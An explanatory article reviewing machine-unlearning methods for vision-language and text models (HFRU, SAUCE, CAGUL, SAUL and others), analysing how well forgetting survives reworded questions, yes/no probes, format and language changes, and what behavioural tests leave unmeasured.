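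Kassem found that a model could raise this reward by producing white space or repeating words, so he also tried a version that penalised text with low probability under a language model. He notes that filters for memorised text had missed it when earlier models wrote it in capitals. An exact-match test is also easy to satisfy. In one of his examples, a sentence gives Alice Green's address and telephone number. If only the street name is changed, the sentence is no longer a verbatim copy, but its similarity score is still about 85% and the telephone number is intact.

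A paraphrase in Kassem's sense can change a fact. His example of a good outcome replaces "187 bob street" with "12 red street". By the standards of the Bruce Lee example, that is a wrong specific answer, and HFRU's rule against invention would forbid the equivalent for a picture. But the change helps Alice because it keeps her address private.

Copyright unlearning is a clearer example of true paraphrase. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) trains text models not to reproduce particular passages word for word while keeping their understanding of the content. The method has worked if a model can still summarise a page of a novel but can no longer recite it, though this would be a failure if the aim were to remove knowledge of the plot.

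For HFRU's dogs, the aim is to remove the concept, so "a golden retriever" is an evasion even if it uses no word on the list. Faces are less clear-cut because the aim could be to withhold only a person's name or to keep the model from revealing who is in a photograph. Calling Alex Ferguson "the former manager of Manchester United" meets the first aim but defeats the second almost as completely as naming him would.

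## Whether forgetting holds when the question is reworded

Forgetting might depend on how the user phrases the question, even if a scorer caught every hint of a dog in the model's answers. Jia and colleagues tested this by asking the original training question, a reworded question and a yes/no question about each picture. For faces, the reworded question was "Please identify the person in the image".

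### HFRU and the older methods

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the original, reworded and yes/no questions, in that order. Scores for open questions come from HFRU's word lists, and scores for yes/no questions depend only on whether the model answers "yes".

| Method | Animals: forgetting | Animals: retention | Faces: forgetting | Faces: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.00 / 9.00 / 1.25 | 95.69 / 93.84 / 90.15 | 22.33 / 17.67 / 1.33 | 80.57 / 81.14 / 99.29 |
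| Gradient ascent | 100.00 / 17.50 / 71.50 | 8.13 / 73.89 / 19.21 | 100.00 / 91.67 / 5.33 | 0.00 / 12.86 / 97.29 |
| NPO | 9.50 / 8.75 / 1.75 | 98.65 / 98.40 / 93.10 | 98.67 / 38.67 / 1.33 | 3.71 / 52.14 / 98.86 |
| RMU | 92.50 / 99.00 / 2.25 | 8.74 / 0.25 / 97.41 | 69.67 / 92.00 / 41.67 | 46.14 / 15.71 / 96.71 |
| SimNPO | 78.75 / 48.00 / 99.50 | 79.43 / 91.26 / 0.86 | 95.00 / 99.67 / 35.33 | 4.57 / 0.29 / 83.57 |
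| SAUCE | 99.75 / 63.50 / 93.75 | 0.12 / 59.61 / 4.06 | 93.67 / 94.33 / 92.00 | 70.57 / 61.14 / 70.57 |
| HFRU | 99.25 / 99.75 / 99.50 | 99.51 / 96.80 / 96.80 | 99.67 / 99.67 / 96.33 | 99.71 / 99.57 / 99.29 |

Rewording the question made almost no difference to HFRU. Its forgetting score for animals rose from 99.25% to 99.75%, a change of two pictures in about 400, and its score for faces stayed at 99.67%. The scores of several older methods dropped sharply. On animals, gradient ascent fell from 100% to 17.50% and SAUCE from 99.75% to 63.50%. On faces, NPO fell from 98.67% to 38.67%. But RMU's score rose on both tasks, and SAUCE's remained stable on faces.

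The retention scores suggest that the large falls occurred because training had mostly stopped the model from giving useful answers to one particular question, rather than because forgetting failed to carry over to new wording. After gradient ascent, the model named the retained animals and objects in only 8.13% of their pictures when asked the original question, but in 73.89% when asked the reworded one. With the reworded question, it also described the dogs again. Retention rose in the same way for SAUCE on animals, from 0.12% to 59.61%, and for NPO on faces, from 3.71% to 52.14%.

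Whenever forgetting fell by more than ten points between the two open questions in Jia and colleagues' experiments, retention rose. These older methods had rarely removed dogs while leaving horses alone, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether selective forgetting usually survives rewording. It mainly shows that general damage can depend on how a question is worded.

### Reading forgetting together with retention

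A model that answers "no" to every yes/no question scores 100% for forgetting and 0% for retention. SimNPO came close to this on animals, with 99.50% for forgetting and 0.86% for retention. Judged by the forgetting score alone, it would seem to have forgotten dogs and elephants as thoroughly as HFRU did.

A simple way to combine the two scores is

selectivity = forgetting + retention − 100.

A model that says "yes" to *a*% of the questions, whatever the picture shows, has a forgetting score of 100 − *a* and a retention score of *a*, so its selectivity is 0. On open questions, a model also has a selectivity of 0 if it names what it sees equally often in both sets. Perfect forgetting with perfect retention gives a selectivity of 100.

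By this measure, HFRU scores between 95 and 100 on all three questions for both tasks. Gradient ascent scores about 8 on the original animal question and −9 on the reworded one, so its fall from 100% to 17.50% took it from almost no selective forgetting to none. SimNPO is a better example of selective forgetting weakening under new wording. Its selectivity on animals fell from 58 to 39 on the reworded question and to less than 1 on the yes/no question. SAUCE's selectivity on faces fell only from 64 to 55 on the reworded question and was 63 on the yes/no question.

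Jia and colleagues summarise each method by averaging its six forgetting and retention scores. A model that has forgotten nothing and a model that no longer recognises anything both average about 50. On animals, for example, the unmodified model averages 49.16 and gradient ascent 48.37, although they behave very differently.

HFRU's forgetting may be stable partly because the method changes the image encoder, which receives the picture but not the question and so produces the same vectors however the question is worded. With the decoder frozen, training could not teach the model to avoid mentioning dogs only after the words "Please describe this image". When Jia and colleagues trained the decoder too, HFRU's forgetting on yes/no questions dropped sharply. But changing the encoder doesn't guarantee stability. SAUCE also changes features inside the encoder, yet the SAUCE model mentioned the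 forgotten animals far more often when the question was reworded. The decoder can use the same vectors differently depending on what the user asks.

### Sketches and a second model

Jia and colleagues kept all the PACS sketches out of training, so the sketches test whether forgetting holds when the type of picture changes as well as the question. Judging by the increments in the scores, the test used about 1,500 sketches of dogs and elephants. HFRU's forgetting score was 99.47% on the original question, 100% on the reworded one and 98.88% on the yes/no one, with retention of about 95% on all three.

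Before unlearning, the model already left out the animal's name in 24.14% of its answers to the original question about sketches and 28.97% of its answers to the reworded one, so there was less to forget than with the other pictures. Jia and colleagues also give no hallucination rates for sketches, so a model that called a sketched dog a horse would count as having forgotten dogs.

SimNPO's results on sketches also held fairly well between the two open questions. Forgetting fell from 97.82% to 93.65%, while retention rose from 80.68% to 90.73%. On the yes/no question, though, the SimNPO model never answered "yes" for a retained concept, so its perfect forgetting score is not evidence of forgetting.

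With Qwen3-VL-4B, rewording mattered even less to most methods. The columns below have the same meaning as before.

| Method | Animals: forgetting | Animals: retention | Faces: forgetting | Faces: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.50 / 1.50 / 0.75 | 98.65 / 99.01 / 99.13 | 67.67 / 73.33 / 16.33 | 61.29 / 61.14 / 88.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 / 10.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 78.08 / 98.15 | 97.33 / 98.33 / 96.00 | 22.57 / 18.00 / 4.14 |
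| NPO | 1.75 / 2.25 / 1.75 | 98.65 / 98.28 / 98.65 | 91.67 / 90.67 / 71.00 | 52.29 / 52.57 / 77.00 |
| SimNPO | 97.25 / 96.50 / 21.75 | 72.41 / 65.76 / 93.47 | 99.00 / 99.00 / 13.33 | 30.29 / 28.14 / 63.86 |
| SAUCE | 51.50 / 51.00 / 81.25 | 96.92 / 96.55 / 80.05 | 99.00 / 98.67 / 99.67 | 30.43 / 30.43 / 23.71 |
| HFRU | 98.75 / 98.50 / 99.00 | 99.26 / 99.51 / 98.65 | 99.67 / 99.33 / 99.67 | 99.86 / 99.57 / 99.86 |

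On faces, none of the eight older methods that Jia and colleagues tested lost more than one point of forgetting when they reworded the question. NPO lost one point, compared with 60 on the smaller model. On animals, SimNPO and SAUCE also changed little, although gradient ascent collapsed again. How much forgetting depends on wording therefore varies with the model and the task as well as the method.

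On Qwen3-VL-4B, HFRU still stands out for combining forgetting with retention, but not for how well its forgetting survives the reworded question. The face results make every method look somewhat better than it is, because this model already recognised the three forget-set people less often than the other people. Its selectivity on the original question was 29 before unlearning, 44 after NPO and almost 100 after HFRU.

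The older methods differ more clearly on yes/no questions, but forgetting on one type of question does not guarantee forgetting on the other. SimNPO left out the forgotten animals in 97.25% of descriptions, but gave an answer other than "yes" to only 21.75% of the questions that named them. RMU showed the opposite pattern on faces: its forgetting was 63.00% on the original question, slightly below the unmodified model's, but 91.67% on yes/no questions, with 82.86% retention.

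### How much one reworded question can show

HFRU tests only one reworded question for animals and one for faces. Both are short English questions that call for much the same kind of answer as the originals. A user could instead ask in another language, ask "What breed is it?", or ask what to feed the animal in the picture. Someone who wants a person's name might ask for a newspaper caption.

Testing hundreds of pictures doesn't make up for testing only one rewording. One failure in 400 pictures puts the plausible failure rate for that question at no more than about 1.4%, but doesn't measure the rate for other questions. Suppose a share q of all reasonable rewordings would make the model recognize the dog again. A single rewording picked at random would miss the problem with probability 1 − q, so even if half of all rewordings failed, the test would miss the problem half the time. The probability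 that n rewordings picked at random would all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that fewer than one rewording in ten would fail, one would need 29 random rewordings to pass without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

This would take little compute. The animal test has about 400 forget-set pictures and 800 retain-set pictures, so testing 29 rewordings on every picture would require roughly 35,000 answers of at most 512 tokens each, with no further training.

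Jia and colleagues also collected only one answer per question, at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable wording. A user who asks again or uses a higher temperature might see the forgotten name even if it did not appear in the test. Each result comes from one training run, so a second run could produce a model that answers the reworded question differently.

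### When "yes" is always the right answer

The yes/no test has a different weakness. Each question names what the picture shows, so a model could get perfect scores without using the picture, by answering "no" if the question contains "dog" or "elephant" and "yes" otherwise. Measuring selectivity would not detect this, because both scores would be 100%.

With the decoder frozen, HFRU can't have learned this rule from the question, because the encoder never receives the question. But the encoder could have learned to add something to every picture's vectors that makes the decoder answer "no" to "dog" without changing its other answers. The rule itself is more plausible for Qwen3-VL-4B on faces, where the first stage also trained the decoder.

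A few additional questions would help to separate these explanations.

| Question | Picture | What the answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there any horse in the image?" | A dog, then a guitar | Whether the model says "yes" to any retained word |
| "Is there any dog in the image?" | A horse | How often the word gets a "yes" without a dog |
| "Is there an animal that barks?" | A dog, then a horse | Whether the "no" depends on the word "dog" |
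| "Did this man manage Manchester United?" | Alex Ferguson, then Arsène Wenger | Whether the "no" depends on Ferguson's name |

For retained concepts, the questions about things that are not in the picture would show whether the model tends to say "yes" regardless of the picture. For the forgotten concept, counting answers might not be sensitive enough, because a model that always answers "no" when asked about a dog would also be right about every horse. Its probabilities could still differ between dog and horse pictures. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 for dog pictures and 0.01 for horse pictures, it answers "no" each time, but anyone who can read the probabilities can tell which pictures contain dogs.

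A suitable measure is the chance that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen picture without a dog. A value of 0.5 would mean that this probability no longer separates the two groups, while a value near 1 would mean that it still does and only the threshold for saying "yes" has moved. Researchers can calculate this for Qwen models, since their weights are public.

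Questions that describe the concept without naming it would test whether the model has lost only the link between a picture and a name. If it answers no when asked whether a picture shows a dog, but yes when asked whether it shows an animal that barks, it has kept most of the concept. The unmodified model would first have to answer the descriptive question correctly, since a small model might not connect a photograph of a dog with barking.

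### Changing the format in text-only models

Researchers have studied the effect of wording in more detail with text-only models. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) argue that unlearning methods depend heavily on the form of their training examples, which they call form-dependent bias. They built a benchmark about 200 famous people, with prompts in four formats: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question the model must answer by spelling out one character at a time.

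They describe two kinds of failure. In cross-task transfer failure, forgetting weakens as the test format becomes less like the training format. In unseen-token generalisation failure, the model still gives the information when it can use tokens that training never suppressed. For instance, a model might no longer complete "Stephen King was born in" with "1947" but still choose option A when A stands for 1947.

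The table shows how far each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B, as a percentage of its original value. The first number in each cell is for the people to be forgotten and the second for the people to be kept.

| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
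| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Concept redirection | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 25 / 3 | 29 / 2 |

Refusal training used question-and-answer pairs, and its effect nearly vanished on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary passages about each person. They worked about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well when the answer was a letter or had to be spelled out.

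The multiple-choice column somewhat exaggerates the problem, because with four options a model that knows nothing still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%. Llama-3-8B started at 71%, so complete forgetting would reduce this by only about 65%. Gradient ascent achieved roughly 31% of the possible drop, still well below its 49% on blanks, and refusal training achieved about 9%.

Refusal training and NPO also made correct answers less likely for people the model was meant to remember. Refusal training cut the probability of correct answers to direct questions by 58% for the forgotten people and by 48% for the others. On Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of correct spelled-out answers by 80% for the forgotten people and by 72% for the others. Ye and colleagues attribute most of that apparent forgetting to general damage to the model.

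Concept redirection, the researchers' own method, changes one weight matrix so that a name such as "Stephen King" activates the model's representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump. It did best in all four formats on Llama-3-8B, but forgetting still depended on the format, with reductions ranging from 25% to 71%. The edit responds to the model's activation at the end of the person's name, so a question that describes King without naming him might not trigger it.

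These experiments change the task as well as the wording of the question, so they are closer to HFRU's yes/no questions than to its reworded ones. HFRU's penalty never applies to the token "yes", and a model with the second kind of failure should keep outputting it. Gradient ascent on faces produces this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but HFRU does not appear to, judging by its current questions.

### Rewording alone in text-only models

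*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) changed only the wording of the questions, not their format. A GPT model rewrote each of 1,017 questions from TOFU and its companion sets once, with instructions to preserve the meaning and correct answer, change the sentence structure, and avoid copying more than three consecutive words. For example, "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" became "In which location is the Eiffel Tower situated?"

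In automatic checks, the reworded questions had an average word overlap with the originals of 0.50 (ROUGE-L) and an average similarity in meaning of 0.93, measured with a sentence encoder. The set covers more wordings than HFRU's single template, but each fact gets only one new question, and a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is identical.

SAUL, their method, trains the model on the retain set while requiring its loss on the forget set to stay above a chosen threshold. Once the model meets that requirement consistently, training no longer pushes it to forget. They compared SAUL with BLUR, which nests forgetting and retention in one optimisation problem, and PDU, which maximises forgetting while limiting the damage to retained knowledge. The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions that Llama-3.2-1B still answered correctly, as judged by GPT-5.1, after unlearning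 1% or 10% of the invented authors.

| Method | 1%: original | 1%: reworded | 10%: original | 10%: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 | 67.0 |
| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| SAUL | about 1 or less | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

SAUL's forgetting held when the questions were reworded. PDU's also held with the large forget set, but with the small one, rewording raised its rate of correct answers from 8.3% to 36.7%. In the 1% test, BLUR answered the reworded questions about as well as a model without unlearning. A method can therefore pass a paraphrase test with one forget set and fail it with another, which is one more reason to be cautious about HFRU's two small sets of concepts.

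The unmodified model also did worse on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had learned these invented facts from a fixed set of questions. Some apparent forgetting on a paraphrase test could therefore be a failure to understand the new question. HFRU's animal test largely avoids this problem, since the unmodified model did almost as well on the reworded question as on the original.

Choi and colleagues also trained each TOFU model five times. In the 1% test, SAUL's average word overlap with the correct answers was 0.02 on the original questions and 0.13 (standard deviation 0.22) on the reworded ones. Four runs near 0.03 and one near 0.5 would give that mean and standard deviation, so a researcher who trained only once could have reported either a low or a high overlap. GPT-5.1 graded few answers as correct overall, so the high overlap may come from wrong answers that repeat words from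 the question.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small sentence encoder compares each incoming question with groups of forgotten material. If the similarity is high enough, the system rotates the model's internal activations away from the forgotten content. Turani and colleagues report that the method is invariant to paraphrase. This stability comes from the encoder, which places texts on the same topic close together whatever their wording. They acknowledge that the information stays in the weights. A question that avoids the topic altogether might not trigger the rotation.

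Turani and colleagues also found that an instruction to refuse worked much less well than changing the activations. They kept the same switch but had it add the instruction instead. With the 1% forget set, this scored 0.13 on a forgetting scale where higher is better, compared with 0.68 for the full method. The answers had an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.80 with those the model was meant to forget, compared with 0.50 for the full method. The forgetting scale depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which an instruction may leave high even when the model refuses, but the high overlap shows that the model often didn't refuse.

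## Forgetting in the image encoder and in the language decoder

A keyword penalty determines which words a model should stop writing, but not which part of the model has to change. If training can adjust the language decoder, the decoder may become less likely to write "dog" even though the image vectors it receives haven't changed. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues freeze the decoder during GRPO and train only the image encoder.

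### Moving features without losing information

If the decoder is frozen and the probability of "dog" drops, the image vectors must have changed, because the old vectors would give every answer the same probability as before. If the decoder can change too, the probability can drop whether or not the vectors have changed.

The changed vectors also affect answers to yes/no questions, although HFRU penalises only descriptions. A trainable decoder could learn to avoid "dog" in descriptions and still answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows one.

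But the encoder's vectors can change without losing information. Suppose the encoder summarised each picture in two numbers, u and v, and the frozen decoder wrote "dog" whenever u was above 0.5 and ignored v. The original encoder gives dogs the values (1, 0). If training moves them to (0, 1), the decoder writes "animal" instead, yet v still identifies every dog. A real encoder produces hundreds of long vectors for each picture, so there are many more ways to change them while keeping the information.

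HFRU can succeed only if the encoder keeps some information about the forgotten concept. The trained model should call a horse a horse and a dog an animal, so the encoder has to give them different vectors. If it gave dogs the same vectors as horses, the decoder would call dogs horses, which would be an object hallucination. In the face experiment, which used ten people, an apology also suggests that the picture shows one of the three the model was trained to forget.

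This doesn't mean HFRU failed, because a model that had never learned about dogs could still tell a dog from a horse. A more useful test would be to train a simple classifier on the vectors and see whether it can separate dogs from animals that played no part in the training, such as cats and foxes. Its accuracy would mean little unless it were compared with the accuracy on an encoder trained without dogs. The classifier might do well even on that encoder's vectors, since it learns from labelled examples and dogs don't look much like cats. Jia and colleagues report neither the classifier nor the comparison.

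### Training the whole model instead

To test their choice, Jia and colleagues also ran HFRU with every parameter trainable, using the supervised first stage alone, GRPO alone and both together. All three versions did worse than the encoder-only ones, and forgetting on yes/no questions fell sharply. The researchers' explanation is that when the decoder is trainable, training can adjust the probabilities of words and leave the visual concept in place.

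The result fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't establish it, because no version trained the decoder alone and the encoder could also change in the full-model runs. If the explanation is right, the vectors for dog pictures should have moved much less in the full-model runs than in the encoder-only runs. Measuring this would take no further training.

HFRU's first-stage results on faces suggest the same thing. This stage trained all of Qwen3-VL-4B, which then left out the forgotten names in 99% of its answers to the open question. But it answered yes/no questions about those people with something other than "yes" only 24% of the time, compared with 16% before training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with only its encoder trained, reached 99.67% and 91.67% on the same two measures. The yes/no selectivity scores are about 8 for the fully trained model and 67 for the encoder-only one. The comparison is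 loose, though, because the two first stages also differed in length and in their training answers.

Encoder-only training doesn't guarantee forgetting on yes/no questions either. With GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost never named the forgotten people but still answered "yes" about half the time when the question supplied the name. A weaker trace of the face may be enough for a "yes", because the decoder only has to give "yes" a higher probability than "no", while writing "Ferguson" requires giving that name a higher probability than every other continuation.

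In a later survey, *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, the same research group (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they change all the parameters, the image encoder, a selected subset of parameters, or only the computation while the model runs. They report that encoder-only methods tend to do better on yes/no questions than methods that train the whole model. This finding is useful support, but not an independent replication.

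### Pictures made from hidden states

Jia and colleagues also try to show what information the model extracts from a picture. They give Qwen2.5-VL-3B a picture with no question and record the vectors in the last layer of the whole model. A small mapping network converts these into the kind of vectors produced by CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. An image generator with an add-on called IP-Adapter then uses the converted vectors to produce a new picture. If the model's vectors still encode a face in detail, the new picture should resemble that face.

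Only the mapping network needs training. Jia and colleagues train it on VGGFace2 faces, keeping Qwen and CLIP frozen. If c₁ to c_n are the converted vectors for a face and v₁ to v_n are CLIP's own, a loss of the kind they describe is

L = average of (1 − cos(cᵢ, vᵢ)) + 0.5 · (1 − cos(c̄, v̄)),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and c̄ and v̄ are the averages over the whole picture. The first term compares the vectors region by region, and the second compares the overall impression.

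According to Jia and colleagues, the pictures show that the older methods mostly left the visual features of the forget set intact, while HFRU changed them and preserved those of other concepts. Such pictures are better evidence that information remains than that it has gone. If a reconstruction clearly shows Alex Ferguson, something in the vectors must identify him. But the likeness may exaggerate how much detail is left, since the mapping network and the image generator have both learned from many faces and can fill in features.

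A poor likeness is much weaker evidence, because the mapping network learned to convert the original model's vectors. If HFRU moves a face from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as in the two-number example, the network will convert it incorrectly even though no information has been lost. Training a new mapping network on the unlearned model's vectors would be a fairer test. If the new network recovered the face, the poor likeness came from using an outdated network.

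The choice of layer also matters because the decoder can use image information at every layer when it writes an answer, so a detail missing from the last layer may have influenced the answer earlier. Since HFRU's decoder is frozen, a changed reconstruction shows that the encoder's output changed, but the decoder's output had already shown that. Jia and colleagues describe the reconstructions as qualitative and don't measure their likeness to the originals. A face-recognition program could measure it by comparing the two for all 300 forget-set test pictures.

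### SAUCE: reversing features in the encoder

SAUCE also acts on the encoder but leaves its weights alone. Li and colleagues attach a sparse autoencoder to the encoder's second-to-last layer. This is a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from the list. For a vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre,

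where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W and b terms are learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a small penalty on the size of the features:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁.

For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one of their two test models, the vector has 1,024 numbers and the list has 64 times as many entries, or 65,536 features. Training the autoencoder on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, took the researchers around 54 hours on one GPU. Some of the features respond to a single kind of object, such as trains, violins or toilets.

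SAUCE finds the features for fish by comparing pictures with and without fish. Each feature's score is its share of the total activation in the fish pictures minus its share in the others. A feature that accounts for 4% of the activation in fish pictures and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.035. While the model runs, SAUCE multiplies the highest-scoring features by −0.5 and passes the reconstructed vector to the next layer.

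Li and colleagues tested 60 concepts, including objects, sports, colours, emotions and materials. The table shows forgetting, in percent, on open and yes/no questions, alongside the best result from four older methods.

| Model and concepts | SAUCE | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, objects and sports | 86.3 / 91.5 | 74.6 / 79.7 |
| LLaVA, colours, emotions and materials | 83.1 / 87.4 | 61.3 / 64.6 |
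| Llama 3.2 11B, objects and sports | 93.8 / 94.1 | 78.0 / 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, colours, emotions and materials | 86.3 / 90.5 | 63.8 / 66.6 |

SAUCE did better on yes/no questions than on open ones in every row, as one might expect from a method that changes visual features. All four older methods, which update the model's weights, did too. Older training objectives therefore don't inevitably cause poor forgetting on yes/no questions, although Jia and colleagues' comparisons can give that impression.

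SAUCE also changes features while preserving much of the information in them. Suppose a fish feature has the value 2 when a fish is present and 0 otherwise. After SAUCE, the values are −1 and 0, which distinguish pictures with fish from those without just as reliably. The answers change because the later layers have learned to associate fish with positive values. Setting the feature to zero would remove this difference, though other features might still indicate a fish.

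### Altering a few visual tokens

Cross-modal attention guided unlearning, or CAGUL, intervenes between the encoder and the decoder. Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025) used it in *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* to make models withhold some facts about a person while still answering other questions about them. They worked with invented profiles attached to 400 synthetic faces, and the information to be forgotten was the health and criminal records in 40 of those profiles.

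CAGUL starts with a small classifier that looks at the image vectors and predicts whether the picture shows one of the 40. If so, the system finds the vectors that matter least to the current question. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights some parts of its input more than others, and the score for image vector i is

αᵢ = (1 / (n_q · n_h)) · Σ A,

where A is the attention that one question token gives to the image vector in one of the model's n_h attention heads, and the sum covers all heads and all n_q question tokens. A small trained network then alters the vectors with the lowest scores, 200 out of 6,404 for Llama 3.2 11B and 20 out of 1,369 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It learns to make the frozen model refuse private questions and answer the others correctly.

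The table shows the average percentage of the correct answer's keywords that appear in the reply. "Before" scores were measured after the models had learned all the profiles. The retrained model learned the profiles without the private facts. The "Weights trained" method uses the same kind of training answers as CAGUL but updates the model itself.

| Model | Version | Private facts | Private facts, reworded question | Other facts, same people |
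|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before | 39.68 | 24.59 | 30.69 |
| Llama | Retrained | 15.75 | 11.45 | 47.12 |
| Llama | Weights trained | 0.37 | 0.34 | 61.44 |
| Llama | CAGUL | 1.70 | 0.43 | 64.35 |
| Qwen | Before | 56.92 | 45.62 | 53.51 |
| Qwen | Retrained | 14.52 | 10.70 | 54.23 |
| Qwen | Weights trained | 51.32 | 30.63 | 96.30 |
| Qwen | CAGUL | 37.13 | 23.78 | 40.01 |

On Llama, CAGUL nearly eliminated the private facts from the answers, even when the researchers reworded the questions. The model also got better at recalling the facts it was supposed to keep. On Qwen, the keyword score for private facts stayed above half its original value, and the score for other facts about the same people fell by a quarter. Each figure comes from a single run.

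With CAGUL, the Llama model produced 1.70% of the keywords, well below the 15.75% from a retrained model that never learned the private facts and presumably guessed from similar profiles. CAGUL's lower rate therefore reflects a model that refuses to answer, rather than one that behaves as if it had never learned the facts. The facts must still be in the model, because the researchers had taught them to the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, and CAGUL changes neither.

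When Bhaila and colleagues added random noise to the same vectors instead of the learned changes, Llama still scored 37.75% on private facts, almost as high as before unlearning. Disturbing the vectors wasn't enough to suppress the facts, so the learned changes seem to work as a signal to refuse.

HFRU's encoder could learn a similar signal, especially on faces, where the reward includes a bonus for the word "sorry". It could add whatever pattern makes the frozen decoder apologise in response to every picture of Ferguson, while leaving most of his other features unchanged. The yes/no test might not detect this, because it counts an apology, like a "no", as forgetting.

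### What tests of behaviour leave open

HFRU uses only one answer per picture, so it could also miss the kind of leak that *Leak@k* describes in text-only models, where only some of a model's answers contain the information. If each answer independently reveals the concept with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

HFRU's forgetting score of 99.25% for animals means that about three answers in 400 contained a listed word. If every picture carried the same 0.75% risk, the chance of seeing a listed word at least once would be about 7% after ten answers and 53% after a hundred. If instead three pictures in 400 always produced a listed word and the rest never did, asking again would make no difference. Both cases give the same score. Drawing a hundred answers for each picture, at the sampling temperature used in deployment, would distinguish them.

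Some researchers try to recover the forgotten knowledge as well as asking ordinary questions. Lin and colleagues did this for vision-language models, using added context and further training. They found many existing methods vulnerable and concluded that current approaches often hide knowledge instead of fully removing it.

Such tests can also make forgetting look less complete than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some of them teach the model the information they are supposed to detect. They took a text model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, which therefore could not have known TOFU's invented authors. After they trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of them to recover,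 so it must have learned patterns in the questions. An unlearned model that improved in the same way might wrongly appear to have retained the facts.

Feng and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the task. One test nearly restored a model's original accuracy when they scored the probabilities of the answer letters, but made little difference when the model had to write out its answer. They recommend adding as little information as possible during a test and checking the kinds of task people will use the model for. The first recommendation applies equally to a classifier or mapping network trained on an unlearned encoder's vectors, since labelled pictures of dogs add information.

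In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) worry more about privacy claims based on tests that are too narrow than about tests that are too harsh. They distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model appears to have forgotten on a particular set of questions, from information inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by any of a specified range of methods. They call each way of reaching the information an access path, such as rewording, translation or a change from text to pictures.

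Their evidence comes from text models and a version of TOFU in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed TOFU's test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in Devanagari. Unlearning in Hindi did not carry over consistently to the other languages. Human reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the failure.

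The test is less demanding than it sounds, because an unlearned model can pass without being equivalent to one trained without the forget set. The test compares the two models and counts a p-value above 0.1 as a pass, which means only that it found no clear difference between them. Lizzo and Heck also tested only their own unlearning method, on fictional facts, and they don't claim that failures of the same size would occur elsewhere.

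They acknowledge that testing on a fixed set of questions takes fewer resources and may be the only practical option, but argue that a pass then supports only a claim about those questions. They want benchmarks to start with the original questions, then test other access paths, and then include deliberate attempts to recover what was unlearned. HFRU's reworded questions, yes/no questions and sketches cover part of the second stage.

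Training only the encoder does not change how a model answers questions asked without a picture, because those questions never pass through the encoder. If the decoder is unchanged, the model answers "Who is Alex Ferguson?" exactly as before. That may be acceptable if the aim is to stop strangers from identifying him in a photograph. It would not achieve Ma and colleagues' aim of removing private facts, because anyone who already knew the name could still ask for them.
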